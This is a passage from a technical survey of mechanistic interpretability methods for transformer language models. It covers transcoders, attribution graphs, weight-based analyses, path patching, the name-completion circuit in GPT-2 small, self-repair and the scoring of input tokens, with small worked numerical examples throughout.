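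Their remedy is a transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layer that is much wider but has few active units at a time:

unit activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the real layer's output, plus a penalty on the activations that keeps most of them at zero. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the stream. The contribution of an earlier unit s to the input of a later unit t at the same position is

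contribution = (activation of s) × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

The dot product is a virtual weight that is the same on every prompt, and only the activation depends on the input. For a connection through an attention head, the head's W_OV goes between the two vectors and the attention weight multiplies the result. Each unit still applies a ReLU, so the formula gives exact contributions to the unit's input but not to its output. The advantage is that each step connects one hopefully meaningful unit to another, without thousands of neurons in between.

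The virtual weights can also connect the vocabulary to a unit. Multiplying W_Eᵀ by the unit's encoder vector gives how strongly each token would directly activate the unit. For one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Eastern European surnames.

To test whether such information is enough to understand a unit, Dunefsky and colleagues ran case studies in which they could see activations and weights but none of the text. For one unit in the ninth layer, the strongest paths led back to a semicolon at the current position and to an opening parenthesis, a surname and a year before it. They guessed that the unit responded to semicolons in lists of citations, and checking the text confirmed this. This is a stricter test than explaining a unit after reading its examples, although the full paper reports only a few such cases.

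They also compared transcoder units with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 37. A handful of units from the eleventh MLP layer's transcoder recovered most of the model's performance, and any number of units below 24 did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th unit, which raised the outputs for all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even with all its units, the transcoder performed worse than the original layer.

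### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs on cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder unit reads the stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Replacing all the MLP layers with these units gives a replacement model. The largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million units and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy cases.

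A replacement model that agrees with the original half the time isn't much use for explaining how the original handles a particular prompt, so researchers correct it. They freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales, and add back the transcoder's error at each MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) writes this error as MLP(x) − TC(x), the real layer's output minus the transcoder's. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

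The attribution graph has nodes for the token embeddings, the active units, the errors and the logits. The edge from s to t is

edge = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t on this prompt)

and the input to each unit is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from any bias. The virtual weight here sums every route from s to t that avoids other units, which is the expansion of an attention-only model applied to the stretch between one transcoder unit and the next. An algorithm can compute the sum with a single backward pass and never has to list the routes.

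The error terms guarantee exact agreement on one prompt for any transcoder, however bad, so this agreement is weak evidence that the transcoder is accurate. In the two-token model, suppose a transcoder unit outputs 1.8 where the real neuron outputs 2. An error term of 0.2 makes the total correct. If we remove the head, the real neuron outputs 0. The transcoder unit may also output 0, but the error term stays at 0.2 because it has no inputs.

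Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested how well the corrected model predicts the effects of changes. One layer after a change, the corrected model's response and the original model's had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the responses. The researchers suspect that this is partly due to the frozen normalization scales. Predictions about which units matter were more accurate. The rank correlation between one unit's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first unit was 0.72.

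Error terms can also dominate a graph. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. By default, the graph also leaves out inactive units, which is a gap for the same reason that closed gates are. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" units that other units suppress when it recognizes a name, and explaining a hallucination may require knowing why those units were off.

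Cross-layer transcoders shorten the average path from 3.7 steps, with ordinary transcoders, to 2.3. Part of this reduction may misrepresent the original model's computation. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version moved all of them to the first layer. If the original model does build up the signal step by step, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

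Training takes a large share of the resources. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The graph for a single prompt can then have millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes but also about a fifth of the explained behavior, and people still have to label and group the remaining nodes.

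Researchers have since used these graphs on a range of open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model has active units for "accountant" that help it choose "an" over "a". Boosting such units where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. When the researchers froze all the other units, so that only the direct paths could respond, boosting hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the effect depended on intermediate units that promote "a" or "an", so the direct edges alone would have been misleading.

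Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text. They ran their interventions on a modified model, with transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Such experiments show that the graph describes this modified model correctly, but they are weaker evidence about the original.

### Interference between features that rarely meet

Virtual weights between units don't depend on the prompt, so they can be computed without running the model on any data. But many of the largest are meaningless, which makes them an unreliable map of the whole model. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a unit that promotes names of games, many had no apparent relation to games.

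Accidental connections between units, which researchers call interference, arise because a model has far more features than its stream has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. Two random vectors of length 1 in a 768-dimensional stream usually overlap very little, but a unit compared with ten million others would have a dot product of nearly 0.2 with the closest one by chance. If the two units are never active on the same text, the overlap does no harm, and training does not push the weights to remove it.

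One remedy is to look only at units that are active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Another is to weight each connection by how often its two ends are active together. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, multiplies the virtual weight V from source s to target t by a ratio of averages over a dataset:

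TWERA = V × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations. The ratio is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to how active the target is there. Suppose a dataset has four tokens, and the target's activations on them are 2, 2, 0 and 0.

| Source | Activations | Virtual weight | Ratio | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
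| Interfering | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Suppressing | 0, 0, 5, 5 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the interfering source, which has the largest positive weight. But it ranks the always-active source first despite its tiny weight, and it discards the suppressing source, even though that source may be why the target is inactive on the last two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems in real models, where many extremely small virtual weights have large TWERA values and the measure handles inhibition badly. Even so, many more of the top connections for the games unit were interpretable after the correction.

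The correction also makes the weights depend on data, and virtual weights were attractive because they don't. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object that TWERA values often differ greatly from the raw weights and so depend on the texts used to compute them. If we add a fifth token to the example, on which the target's activation is 2 and the interfering source's is 4, that source's TWERA jumps from 0 to 1.2, the highest value of all, although no weight has changed. TWERA therefore measures the model and the dataset together, which may be reasonable if a connection's importance depends on what the model reads. But it is least reliable for unusual inputs, where a map of the weights would be most useful.

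Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose WeightLens, a method that uses the raw weights. It keeps only connections whose weight is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the average. It traces these back to particular tokens, runs the model on each one, and drops the tokens that don't activate the unit. This check is necessary because outliers also arise by chance. If the weights from a layer of 16,000 units followed a normal distribution, about 20 of them would exceed the threshold on the positive side. The resulting descriptions were as good as or better than those from methods based on activations, but only for units that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For the many units that depend on context, the researchers turned to a second method that uses data.

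Virtual weights of this kind also cover only connections within one position. Connections through attention heads depend on where the heads attend, so a complete map would have to account for attention too.

### Bilinear MLPs

Another approach is to build models whose MLP layers can be expanded exactly. Many current models use gated MLP layers, which multiply two linear readings of the stream together after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear MLP leaves out that function. Its neurons are

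g(x) = (W x) ⊙ (V x)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W and V are weight matrices. Multiplying out a product of two sums gives one term for each pair of inputs. If the neuron in the two-token model read its input twice and multiplied the readings, its output would be

(3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 9 + 1 − 6 = 4

The head contributes 9, the embedding contributes 1, and their interaction contributes −6. If we remove the head, the expansion correctly predicts 1. We don't need to freeze any gates, but as with attention scores, there is no natural way to divide the −6 between the two inputs.

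Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turn this into a way of reading weights. For any output direction, such as a feature or a token's logit, they collect the pairwise terms into a symmetric matrix Q, so that the layer's output in that direction is xᵀ Q x. Splitting Q into eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i gives

output = sum over i of λ_i (v_i · x)²

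The cross terms are gone, so each eigenvector contributes separately. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions account for most of the output.

In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature promotes positive words such as "good" when a feature for negative words coincides with one for negation, as in "not bad". The output feature's matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. If one eigenvector measures s + n and the other s − n, where s is the strength of the sentiment and n the strength of the negation, then (s + n)² − (s − n)² = 4sn, which is zero unless both are present. In the trained model, an approximation from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's activation when it was active. The researchers say they picked this example for its clarity, but most features across three language models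 also had correlations above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation.

This method works only for models trained with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues found that these models reach the same loss as ordinary gated models when trained for the same time, but a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. In deep models, the method also needs a list of meaningful output directions, which the researchers took from sparse autoencoders, so it still depends on data. Normalization also remains an obstacle. The expansion is manageable only for one layer at a time, because each bilinear layer can double the number of inputs multiplied together. After 12 layers, a single term could be a product of 4,096 inputs.

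### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, leave the model as it is and accept a remainder. Their tool is the jet, a generalization of the Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point, the center, by a polynomial. An order-0 jet uses only the function's value at the center, and an order-1 jet adds the slope. To split f(x_1 + x_2), they take a jet centered on each part, multiply the jets by weights that sum to one, and add them:

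f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 × (jet of f at x_1) + w_2 × (jet of f at x_2) + remainder

Doing this at every layer splits a network with L layers into 2^L paths plus a computable remainder. If all the layers are linear, jets of order 1 or higher leave no remainder and recover the exact expansion.

The credit each path gets depends on the order of the jets and their weights, and a higher order doesn't guarantee a better fit. For example, a GELU neuron in the two-token model that receives 3 from the head and −1 from the embedding has a true output of 1.95. With equal weights, order-0 jets give 1.50 for the head's path and −0.08 for the embedding's, leaving a remainder of 0.54. Order-1 jets give 0.99 and −0.20, and the remainder grows to 1.17. If we instead choose the weights to remove the remainder, the head's weight is 0.67 at order 0 and 0.99 at order 1.

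Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the expansions aren't unique and that the remainder need not vanish. They present the method as a way to rewrite a network, not as a strict approximation. It includes some older techniques as special cases, such as the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In several GPT models, the average cosine similarity between the expansion's logits and the model's logits was close to 1 over 100 sentences. This is encouraging, but the expansion's weights can be tuned on each input to shrink the remainder, and a close match in the total doesn't show that the total is divided correctly among the paths.

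The method is attractive mainly because it can evaluate short paths for the entire vocabulary without any text. In OLMo-7B, the path through one early MLP layer promotes the ending "-ing". Removing components that the method had linked to such patterns always lowered the corresponding logits. The drop was about 10 in one case in Llama-2-7B, but only 0.0001 to 0.16 for four attention heads in OLMo-7B. Evaluating many paths can take a long time, since the amount of computation grows with the number of centers and the order of the jets.

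Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained with human feedback to avoid toxic language. On a standard test, the toxicity score fell from 21 to 0, but the probability that short paths assign to toxic word pairs hardly changed, from 0.0345 to 0.0338. With strongly leading prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. Both results indicate that the associations survived the training. However, these paths leave out attention, so they would miss any change the training made there.

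## Finding the paths that matter and testing them

A trained model has too many paths to inspect one by one, and a path with a large value may still not matter. Researchers therefore choose a target to explain, rank the components and paths that contribute to it, and intervene on the top candidates to see whether the target changes. If the result differs from what their proposed circuit predicts, they revise the circuit and test it again.

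### Choosing a target

The target is usually the difference between two logits, which for the Mary and John sentence is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them, although its average probability was 49%.

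Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out of the difference, so a head that promotes names in general gets no credit for choosing the right one. A single logit is also hard to interpret because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that when an existing attribution method, AttnLRP, took such a logit as its target, it explained the arbitrary offset and passed a test of its token scores on only 6% of examples. When the average logit over the vocabulary was subtracted from the target, it passed on 99%. Subtracting the average is a reasonable choice when there is no obvious competing token.

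The choice of target can reverse the sign of a component's contribution. In the two-layer version of the two-token model, head 1 directly raises A's logit, but its contribution is negative if the target is A's lead over B.

### Passing credit backward

UNPACK, the method that *Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces, ranks paths using a single ordinary run of the model, with no gradients, training or interventions. It holds attention weights and neuron activations at the values they took in that run, and works backward from the target:

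1. Give each component a credit equal to its direct contribution to the target.
2. Divide a component's credit among the items it combined, which are source positions for a head and neurons for an MLP layer. Each item's share depends on how much it added in the direction of the target or, further back, in the direction of the component's own output.
3. Divide each item's credit among the earlier components that built it. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, give a third each to the components that shaped its query, its key and its value.
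4. Repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

Recording the component and the branch (query, key or value) at every step gives a named path. The procedure can also start from a particular head to show what feeds it.

In the two-token model, head 2 contributes 2.3 to A's lead, with 1.0 coming from the first position and 1.3 from the last. UNPACK gives the value branch a third of each. Head 1 supplied everything that head 2 read at the first position and 1.6 of the 2.6 it read at the last, so head 1 gets (1.0 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. The embedding of B gets 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. These scores are one third of the path values, 1.8 and 0.5. UNPACK assigns the other two thirds to whatever built the queries and keys, which path values leave out. Its scores are therefore not path values. The equal three-way split is a convention that the model's computation doesn't require.

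Step 2 is based on what each item added because attention weights alone can be misleading. Many heads put a lot of attention on the first token of a text but write almost nothing from it. When the researchers divided credit by attention weight alone, the first token received the most credit on 32% of name-completion prompts, compared with none under their own rule.

Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two earlier components contribute 10 and −9 to a neuron's input. The sum is 1, so a credit of 1 would become credits of 10 and −9, and a few more steps like this would produce enormous scores. UNPACK prevents this with a floor on the denominator:

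denominator = sign of the sum × max(|sum|, 0.8 × sum of absolute values)

Here the denominator is 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, and the credits become 0.66 and −0.59. With this floor, no share can exceed 1.25 times the credit being divided. But most of the credit disappears in this example, because the two shares sum to only 0.07 of the original 1. The floor takes effect whenever more than a tenth of the total absolute contribution has the opposite sign to the rest, so UNPACK's scores are better read as a ranking than as shares of a logit. Some floor is clearly necessary, because the token scores on 15 test prompts were no better than chance without one. Every floor factor from 0.2 to 2 worked about equally well.

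The number of branches grows at every step, so UNPACK drops any credit smaller than 0.001 when it lists paths. It computes the total for each input token separately and exactly. The list can still miss many small paths that matter in combination, especially in deep models.

### Checking the ranking against a known circuit

The Mary and John task offers a natural test, because Wang and colleagues had already established by intervention which heads feed which, and through which input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* applied UNPACK to 100 such prompts, starting from the heads in the first column below and ranking the earlier heads by credit:

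| Receiving heads and input | Expected source | How often found | Median rank | Median rank with first-layer heads included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, queries | S-inhibition heads | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Duplicate-token heads | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads, values | Induction heads | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction heads, keys | Previous-token heads | 98% | 3 | 7 |

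The ranking also distinguishes between the query and key branches. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the sources of the name movers' queries but only tenth among the sources of their keys, where they appeared 48% of the time. This is good evidence that credit can help find the right connections, although the researchers already knew the answer and counted any head with the expected role as a success.

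The last column shows the main weakness. Components in the first layer (layer 0 in the paper) get high credit on every prompt. Individual first-layer heads received up to 13% of the credit flowing into the name movers, while the top S-inhibition head received 1.5%.

To test whether this credit depended on the task, the researchers ran matched prompts with three different names, so no name was repeated. One first-layer head's share barely changed, from 13.3% to 13.6%, while the share of a duplicate-token head feeding the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. The first-layer heads thus behave like a constant bias, contributing whether or not the task is present.

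Such a comparison requires a suitable control prompt, which isn't always available. For the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1737 to the year 17", the researchers had no such prompt and could only exclude the first layer by hand. UNPACK then ranked most of the known sources near the top, but one head that earlier interventions had identified ranked 31st among the inputs to its MLP layer.

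In a separate test, the researchers compared scores for connections with the effects of cutting them. For attention, the score measures how unevenly a component's output changes a later head's attention scores across positions, since an equal change at every position doesn't affect the softmax. For MLP layers, it measures the size of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. To cut the connections, the researchers subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between the scores and this worsening was between 0.72 and 0.96.

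These correlations are encouraging, but the researchers tested only five components per layer and chose them to span the range of scores, which makes a correct ordering easier. The test also used scores from before the backward division of credit, so it supports the individual connections but provides little evidence about whole paths.

### Path patching

UNPACK measures what a path contributed in one run. Researchers test whether the model depends on a path by changing the values passed along it. Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called path patching, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalized it into a formal way of stating and testing which paths account for a behavior.

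The method uses two prompts and two components, a sender and a receiver. The receiver can be a single input of a head, such as its query.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save every head's output from both.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the changed prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what reaches the receiver.
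3. Run the original prompt once more. Replace the receiver's input with the one recorded in step 2, and let everything after it respond normally.
4. Measure the change in the target, and average it over many prompts.

If the receiver is the logits, step 2 already gives the result. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLP layers during step 2, so their "direct" connection between two heads includes routes through MLP layers as well as the residual stream.

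Path patching can separate effects that patching a whole head would merge. Take "A B" as the original prompt in the two-token model and "B B" as the changed one. Head 1 writes nothing from B, so its output on the changed prompt is zero. We keep head 2's attention fixed and measure A's lead over B:

| What we patch | Logits of A and B | A's lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2.7, 2.6) | 0.1 | |
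| Head 1 to the logits | (2.3, 1.0) | 1.3 | +1.2 |
| Head 1 to head 2's values | (0.9, 2.6) | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Both | (0.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Head 1 works against A directly and for A through head 2. Each change equals the path's value with the opposite sign because this example is linear and head 1 outputs zero on the changed prompt. In general, path patching measures the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts, so it doesn't test anything the prompts have in common.

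Wang and colleagues therefore kept the grammar of each sentence in the changed prompts but used three unrelated names. This removes the repeated name while preserving other features, such as the need for a name to come next.

### Tracing the name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and patched each head's direct connection to them at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the lead of "Mary", and the researchers called these three name mover heads. On average, 59% of their attention went to "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed other names through the heads' OV matrices. The input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than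 20% for an average head.

Patching two other heads increased the lead of "Mary". These heads, called negative name movers, attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong.

The researchers next asked what made the name movers attend to "Mary". They patched earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads. Without the normal input from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers patched earlier heads into their values and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. They then patched earlier heads into the induction heads' keys and found previous-token heads.

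The researchers also tested whether this route carries the name "John" or the position of the first "John". When they patched in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the target fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept the position, it fell less than 8% as much. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore mostly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared.

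If the model avoids repeated names, as this account holds, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a short sentence about Mary before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead brought the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit.

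The circuit covers only attention heads, and the role of the MLP layers remained unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

Path patching is also laborious. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In each pair, the earlier head can feed the later one's query, key or value, which makes 28,512 possible connections before counting positions. Ferrando and colleagues describe ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one at a time but needs too many runs to be practical for large models. Gradient methods estimate all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, but they can miss connections when attention is concentrated on one position. A ranking like UNPACK's helps by reducing the number of connections to test.

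### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. They repeated the path patching on the model without these heads and found other heads that now copied "Mary". They called the eight strongest backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like weak name movers, while the rest had behaved in other ways, such as copying both names equally.

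This compensation is called self-repair. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the target, a negative head subtracts 1 and a backup head adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. After we remove the name mover, the negative head subtracts only 0.2 and the backup adds 1.5:

| Head | Before | After | Change due to other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 0 | |
| Negative head | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Backup head | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
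| Total | 2.5 | 1.3 | +1.8 |

The target falls by only 1.2, although the name mover had contributed 3, so the rest of the model compensates for 1.8. The negative head's weaker opposition accounts for 0.8 of that, or 44%. *Copy Suppression* applies this measure to the real circuit and attributes 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. These heads suppress whichever earlier token the model is about to predict, so they have less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting "Mary". Much of this happens through changes in attention, which would not occur in a model with frozen attention patterns.

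McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair because it rewards redundancy. When McGrath's team removed one attention layer, another compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduced the score of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding from special tasks to ordinary training text and single heads, where self-repair was imperfect and noisy and varied considerably between heads.

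*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair happens because a later neuron or head was already opposing the removed component's effect, and removal lifts that opposition, as with the negative head in the example. The paper tests this idea on four instruction-tuned models and on the name-completion circuit. If it is right, many compensating units are already active in the intact model rather than held in reserve, and an expansion that includes their negative contributions could identify them without removing anything. The paper also warns that measuring direct effects on the logits works less well far from the output, which may be why the known compensators are all in late layers.

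The direction of the intervention affects the result when components can replace each other. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish noising, which puts activations from the changed prompt into a normal run, from denoising, which puts normal activations into a run on the changed prompt. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one has little effect because the other still works. Denoising one restores the answer, which shows that it is sufficient. Using both methods reveals redundancy that either alone could miss.

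Self-repair also makes it harder to judge whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations from the prompts with three unrelated names. They found that replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average as a constant. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. However, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Matching the model's performance is therefore not enough to identify the right circuit.

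They added a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still match. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or removed all the heads with one role at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles and had no obvious interpretation, so the account of the circuit is still incomplete.

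### Contribution and causal effect

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared contributions with causal effects in a model he trained with the architecture of GPT-2 small. He divided the model into 46,080 parts, each either a neuron or one of the 64 channels of an attention head, and calculated how much each added to the logit of the predicted token. These contributions, plus the share that comes straight from the embeddings, sum exactly to the logit.

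Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 parts lowered the logit by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the amount expected if removal simply subtracted their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair.

Normalization also distorts this measurement, because it scales up whatever remains after a removal, which changes all the logits together. In the original GPT-2, the measured effect was even negative relative to the prediction. Oskin therefore recommends measuring the difference between the predicted token's logit and the highest other logit, which doesn't change when all logits shift by the same amount.

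The number of parts behind a prediction also depends on how we count them, because contributions can be positive or negative. Suppose four parts contribute 6, 5, 4 and −5, for a total of 10. The first two are enough to reach 90% of that total. If we count absolute contributions, which sum to 20, we need all four. In Oskin's model, 53 parts reached 90% of the signed total for a typical prediction, while 23,971 were needed to reach 90% of the absolute total. An explanation with 53 parts is readable, but it leaves out thousands of other contributions because they happen to cancel.

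Interventions gave different counts again. Removing the top 13 parts typically changed the prediction. In the opposite test, Oskin kept a few parts at the last position, set all the others there to zero, and searched for the smallest set that still produced the same token. A typical set had eight parts. Eight random parts did not reproduce the token for any of the 115 predictions tested.

The eight parts with the largest contributions worked only 7% of the time. A part near the output may need earlier parts to activate it, and those earlier parts can have small direct contributions. This is a strong reason to trace paths as well as rank components. But the search uses the known answer at every step, so it can show that a small sufficient set exists but can't predict one in advance. It can also find quite different sets for the same prediction.

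### Expanding and correcting a two-layer model

In a small model, researchers can test every connection. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this for models with two layers, each containing one attention head and one MLP. The models learn to continue sequences in which each item is one of ten possible states, and the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence follows one of K sets of transition probabilities.

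A model can solve this task in four ways. It can generalize by counting how often each state occurs in the sequence, or by counting which state follows which. It can also use either count to identify which of the K training sets produced the sequence, and then retrieve that set from its weights. During training, the models switched between these strategies, and the researchers looked for a circuit that implements each one.

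They first listed the connections. Each block reads the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, which gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges, counting the final readout as a block. Splitting up the attention heads gives a more detailed graph:

| Receiver | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| First head's query and key | 2 |
| First MLP layer | 2 |
| Second head's query and key | 6 |
| Second MLP layer | 6 |
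| Final readout | 7 |
| Total | 23 |

The last two rows are larger because the second head's output splits into three parts, which come from the embedding, the first head's output and the first MLP layer's output. With the attention pattern fixed, these parts sum to the head's output.

To test an edge, the researchers replaced the vector passing along it with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They kept the edges whose normalized effect exceeded 0.25, then removed all the others at once.

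This second step exposed mistakes in three of the four circuits; only the simplest needed no correction. In the circuit that generalizes from transitions, one edge between the MLP layers was unnecessary. The edge from the second head to the readout had fallen below the threshold, but restoring it noticeably improved the circuit. The researchers added the same edge to the circuit that memorizes using state counts, and removed a direct edge from the embedding to the readout in the one that memorizes using transitions. Testing edges one at a time can miss a connection whose effect is small while the others are intact, and it can keep one that the final circuit doesn't need.

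The expansion also showed that the standard explanation of induction heads was too simple for the circuit that generalizes from transitions. An induction head normally matches the current state's embedding with what the first head wrote. In this circuit, the important queries, keys and values all came through the first MLP layer, so a diagram of the standard mechanism would have had the right overall function but the wrong edges.

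The researchers concluded that the second head in the circuit that memorizes using transitions averages information from the whole sequence into a summary of which training set produced it. To test this, they moved the head's output from one sequence into another. The model then predicted as if the second sequence followed the first one's transition probabilities.

With K = 64 or 128, that memorizing circuit needed many more edges to perform well, although moving the summary between sequences still worked. The researchers had identified a real mechanism, but their short list of edges covered only part of what these models were doing. Testing every edge in a graph with just 23 of them did not guarantee a small and complete circuit.

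### Adding up all paths or following the best one

A method can combine path scores into a score for each input token. Path expansion suggests adding the scores of all paths from a token, because with attention frozen, their sum is the token's exact contribution to the output. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) found that methods that add up all routes through the attention patterns mostly measure how early a token appears.

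Attention rollout scores a token by multiplying the attention weights along each route from it and adding the products. If every step had the same weight, early tokens would get far higher scores regardless of their content, because they have many more routes. In a model with L layers, a signal from a token d positions back can move forward at any layer, so it has C(d + L − 1, L − 1) possible routes through the positions. With 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10^27.

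Jin and colleagues compared such methods with RIFT, which scores a token by its best route. They give each step a conductance c, equal to half the attention weight averaged over heads, plus 0.5 if the signal stays at the same position. The resistance of a route is the sum of 1/c over its steps, and the token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any of its routes. One step with low conductance is enough to make a route poor, since a step with c = 0.01 adds 100 to the resistance.

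The RIFT evaluation measured each token's true influence by replacing it with a similar token and recording how much the answer's score changed. It used 576 prompts for four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, covering lookup tasks and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. RIFT's average rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the model and task, which was 0.23 to 0.50 higher than rollout's. Attention flow, which treats the routes as pipes and calculates how much they can carry together, ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts.

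RIFT succeeds partly by finding the word that contains the answer. On the artificial lookup tasks, simply marking the relevant words would have given a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, and among the remaining words RIFT's correlation dropped to between 0.19 and 0.33. In at least 94% of prompts, the best route from the answer word moved between positions only once, so these tasks hardly test longer chains of heads.

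These results are consistent with the expansion, because rollout and path expansion add different quantities. Rollout uses only attention weights, which are never negative, and ignores the weight matrices that determine what a head writes. Path values can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. Suppose an early token has 1,000 routes with an attention product of 0.001 each, and a later token has one route with 0.3. Rollout scores them 1.0 and 0.3. If half of the early token's routes raise the target logit and the other half lower it by the same amount, the token's net contribution is zero. Oskin's measurements suggest that cancellation is common. Across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution.

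UNPACK's token scores also add up all paths, but with signs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested the scores on GPT-2 small by deleting tokens from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and comparing the damage. The difference was 0.085 in probability, compared with about zero for a random order. The signs can also show that a token suppresses the target. When the target was "John" over "Mary", the first "John" received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%, because the circuit uses the second to suppress the name. In three of five Pythia models, the second "John" received negative credit.

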